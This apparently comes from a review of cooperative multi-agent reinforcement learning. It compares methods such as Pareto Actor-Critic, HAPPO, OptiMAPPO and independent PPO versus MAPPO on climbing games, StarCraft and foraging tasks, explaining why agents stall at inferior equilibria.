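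In Pareto Actor-Critic, a method by Christianos and colleagues, an agent values each action as if its partners would give the best possible reply. Agent 1's three actions in the climbing game are then valued at 11, 7 and 5, whatever agent 2 currently does. A shared critic learns the value of each joint action, so the agents must still train together, although each can act alone afterwards. Assuming the best reply makes sense only if all agents agree on which outcome is best.

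Across five runs per task, Pareto Actor-Critic reached the optimum in the penalty game and in both climbing games. On Boulder Push, where two agents have to push a boulder together and lose reward for pushing alone, it outperformed every algorithm it was compared with. But its return was negative for the first half of training because the agents kept trying the joint push before they could do it reliably.

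Searching for the best reply also takes computation, since with ten agents and five actions each, an agent's partners have 1,953,125 possible joint replies. A variant that needs less computation represents the team's value as a sum of terms for single agents and pairs. It solved the two-agent climbing game but not the three-agent version. The researchers attribute this failure to the variant's inability to represent a reward that depends on three agents at once.

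Overestimated values are another risk. Christianos and colleagues varied how many observed rewards the critic uses before it falls back on its optimistic estimate. With one reward, the critic overestimated returns and the agents performed much worse on a foraging task. With two, five or ten, the agents came close to the maximum return of 1.

Optimism can also mislead agents when rewards are random. An action that usually gives a low reward but occasionally a high one can look better than a reliably good one. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest shrinking negative advantages instead of removing them.

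### Updating in turn

Agents can stall at $(b,b)$ even when they do not update simultaneously. HAPPO and HATRPO update the agents one after another in a random order, with each update taking the earlier ones into account. This avoids having each agent respond to partners who are changing at the same moment, and in theory the team's return never falls. But at $(b,b)$ the first agent to update has no improvement to make, so the next agent is in the same position.

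In Zhao and colleagues' climbing game experiments, HAPPO scored 175 and HATRPO scored 150. HATRPO's score is equivalent to 6 per round, which could mean that agent 1 had moved to $b$ while agent 2 was still playing $c$. It could also be an average of runs that scored 7 and 5 per round.

Le and Ta (2026) identify a separate weakness in *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates*. To reuse data that the old policies collected, each agent has to weight it by the product of all the earlier agents' probability ratios (new policy over old), which can become extremely large. In a game where the team earns 1 if at least half the agents play action 1 and −1 otherwise, the expected weight for the $m$th agent is at least $1.5^{m-1}/2$, or about 219 for the last of 16 agents.

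The growth also appeared in an experiment on a simulated humanoid with 17 agents, each controlling some of the joints, where the variance of HAPPO's advantage estimates reached one million. Le and Ta limit the weights and prove that the resulting method approaches a Nash equilibrium at a rate of $1/\sqrt K$ over $K$ iterations. Limiting the weights should make training more stable, but in the climbing game the method could still converge to the equilibrium with a payoff of 7 instead of the one with 11, because the proof covers convergence to any Nash equilibrium.

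Agents can also anticipate one another's updates. In *K-Level Policy Gradients for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Reddi, Tiboni and colleagues (2025) first compute every agent's ordinary update. They then return to the original policies, recompute each agent's gradient against its partners' updated policies, and repeat this $K$ times. Unlike the opponent-aware learners in the stag hunt, these agents do not consider how their own policies affect their partners' updates.

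The 2-1-0 game shows what the extra levels add. Without clipping, an ordinary update multiplies $p+q-\tfrac23$ by $1+3\eta$. At level $K$ the factor is

$$1+3\eta+(3\eta)^2+\dots+(3\eta)^K.$$

It is always positive, so exact learners stay on the same side of the boundary and reach the same equilibrium as before, only faster. This agrees with the paper's theorem that the learners converge to a local Nash equilibrium. Reddi and colleagues report better scores than existing methods on StarCraft and simulated robots, but those scores could reflect faster learning rather than a better equilibrium.

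### Acting in turn

Ye and colleagues avoid the restriction to product policies during training by letting agents choose actions in turn, with each agent seeing the earlier choices. They treat the sequence of choices as the decisions of a single agent, train that agent with PPO, and then train each separate agent to imitate its part of the learned policy. In a fully observed game, some optimal policy is deterministic, so separate agents can reproduce it without seeing each other's choices. The framework therefore inherits any optimality guarantee that the single-agent method has.

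The researchers tested their method on a task made up of ten matrix games. It solved all ten together, but none of the other methods, including MAPPO and HAPPO, did.

Neural-network agents may still miss the optimal policy even when they can see earlier actions. *Backpropagation Through Agents* (2024) used the climbing and penalty games to test a version of MAPPO in which agents act in turn. This version converged to the optimal policy once the researchers gave each agent a larger encoding of the earlier actions, so how a partner's action is encoded can matter as much as whether the agent sees it.

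Zhao, Gao and Li (2026) argue in *Bridging MARL to SARL* that such methods can still settle on an inferior equilibrium. In their two-action game, the team's reward is 100 if both agents play $B$ and 1 if both play $A$. The reward is -100 if only agent 1 plays $B$, and 0 if only agent 2 does. They describe a run in which agent 1 first tries $B$ while agent 2 plays $A$, after which agent 1 almost stops playing $B$.

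Even independent agents would avoid this failure if they started from uniform play and followed exact gradients. Agent 2's action $B$ averages 50 and its action $A$ averages −49.5, so agent 2 switches to $B$ quickly and agent 1 follows. The failure that Zhao, Gao and Li describe therefore depends on an unlucky sample and a large step together, much like the first match on $b$ in the 2-1-0 game. They support it with an argument but do not measure how often it occurs.

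### Where independent PPO does well

On larger tasks, independent learners often perform far better than the climbing game suggests. In *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?*, Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues (2020) found that independent PPO, with little tuning, could match or beat leading methods that learn a joint value function. In this benchmark, each agent controls one unit in a battle and sees only its surroundings.

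Papoudakis and colleagues' broader comparison gives a more mixed picture. The table shows the best average return over five runs.

| Task | Independent PPO | MAPPO |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 2s_vs_1sc | 20.2 | 20.3 |
| StarCraft, 3s_vs_5z | 19.4 ± 6.2 | 18.2 ± 4.2 |
| StarCraft, corridor | 18.0 ± 3.4 | 17.1 ± 4.4 |
| StarCraft, 3s5z | 13.4 ± 2.1 | 20.4 ± 1.1 |
| StarCraft, MMM2 | 11.4 ± 1.2 | 17.8 ± 0.4 |
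| Foraging, two agents who must cooperate | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Warehouse, four robots | 31.8 ± 10.7 | 49.4 ± 1.2 |

The large gaps more likely come from the quality of the value estimates than from independent PPO getting stuck at an inferior equilibrium, since MAPPO can in principle stall at the same joint policies. Papoudakis and colleagues likewise find centralised information most useful when agents cannot see the full state.

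*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) compares both methods with other algorithms on StarCraft, Hanabi, simulated football and a set of navigation tasks. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned two of the main alternatives, QMix and MADDPG, with a search as large as the one they used for PPO.

More recent comparisons also show no clear advantage for independent or centralised training. *Coordination Matters* (2026) tested agents that divide tasks among themselves. Independent PPO scored 912 ± 91 and MAPPO 865 ± 27 in one setting, while in a larger one independent PPO scored 843 ± 57 and MAPPO 880 ± 30. MAA2C, a simpler method with a centralised critic, scored about 1,573 in both settings. MAPPO also has a centralised critic, so centralisation cannot explain the difference between the two.

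*Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) covers agents whose interests partly conflict. Independent learning matched or outscored centralised training in games that reward lasting reciprocity, but centralised training did better where agents had to coordinate or prevent free-riding. The paper's interpretation of these scores is that centralised training destabilises reciprocal equilibria that independent agents find gradually.

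According to *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), many methods with leading results on StarCraft and football may do worse than standard baselines on other fully cooperative tasks.

### Which tasks cause the stall

The clearest difference between the tasks where agents succeed and those where they fail is a penalty for acting alone. In Level-Based Foraging, agents move around a grid collecting food, and some items can only be lifted by two agents at the same time. Independent PPO and MAPPO both reached the maximum return on Papoudakis and colleagues' two-agent cooperative version, which has no penalty for a failed attempt. Christianos and colleagues used a two-agent version in which a failed attempt subtracts 0.6 from every agent's reward and a successful one gives a reward of 1. MAPPO's return there was about zero, while Pareto Actor-Critic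 learned the task.

A rough calculation shows why a penalty of 0.6 is enough. Suppose both agents stand next to the food and the partner chooses at random among its five actions, so that it tries to lift the food 20% of the time. An agent that tries to lift then earns $0.2-0.8\cdot0.6=-0.28$ on average, compared with +0.2 without the penalty. Ignoring later rewards, lifting is worthwhile only if the partner tries more than 37.5% of the time. The two experiments differ in other ways, but this is the same threshold effect as in the matrix games.

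Zhao and colleagues deliberately created the condition by modifying an existing box-pushing task to penalize agents that do not push at the same time. MAPPO then scored 0, while OptiMAPPO reached the optimum of 1.6.

Ye and colleagues built a StarCraft map with a deliberate local optimum, which most maps are not designed to have. The agents' three units face three similar units, a weak Zergling close by, and a Baneling that explodes with heavy damage over an area. The agents can prevent the explosion only if all three fire at the Baneling. If just one switches its fire from the Zergling to the Baneling, the explosion still happens and the Zergling takes longer to kill. MAPPO stayed at the local optimum of firing at the Zergling, while Ye and colleagues' method left it after about four million steps. They averaged their results over only three runs, but on this map the local optimum was known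 in advance.

Their explanation for an ordinary map, 1c3s5z, is weaker. MAPPO did worse there than their own method, which won nearly 100% of games, and they conclude that MAPPO had reached a local optimum. But HAPPO, which has no guarantee beyond a Nash equilibrium, also won nearly 100%. Christianos and colleagues, who used the same map to test a larger team, say that it lacks the combination of high risk and high reward that causes problems elsewhere.

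The cause is also uncertain for simulated robots and the Overcooked kitchen game. In Zhao and colleagues' study, OptiMAPPO beat strong baselines on 13 of the 19 tasks and matched them on the other six. On a task where 17 agents jointly make a humanoid stand up, they attribute the baselines' unstable learning to relative overgeneralisation, and they speculate that subtle forms of it explain the performance gaps in Overcooked. However, earlier work that they cite found that ignoring negative advantages, as OptiMAPPO does, can also improve exploration for a single PPO learner. OptiMAPPO's better scores therefore do not show that coordination was the problem.

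In these larger tasks, the researchers also varied the weight given to negative advantages. On a simulated running robot with six agents, performance improved steadily as the weight fell from 0.8 to 0. On one Overcooked layout, a weight of 0.8 worked as well as 0, so a slight change to the ordinary update was enough.

Learning slows when agents rarely earn a joint reward by chance, even if every failure to coordinate carries the same penalty. *Coordinated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2021) includes a game with four agents and nine actions each. If all four play action $i$, the team earns $10i$, and otherwise it loses 40. When agents choose uniformly at random, the other three all play a given action in one of 729 rounds on average. The best action's average reward therefore exceeds the worst one's by only $80/729$, or about 0.11, although single rewards differ by as much as 130. The exact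 gradient points towards the best action, but agents that learn from samples can easily miss this difference.

In the hardest version, the loss for a mismatch on action $i$ also rises to $10i$. As in the climbing game, the best action then brings the largest loss if an agent tries it before the others have learned it. Over 100 runs per game, the paper's own method, which coordinates the size of the agents' updates, outperformed the other methods in almost all the matrix games.
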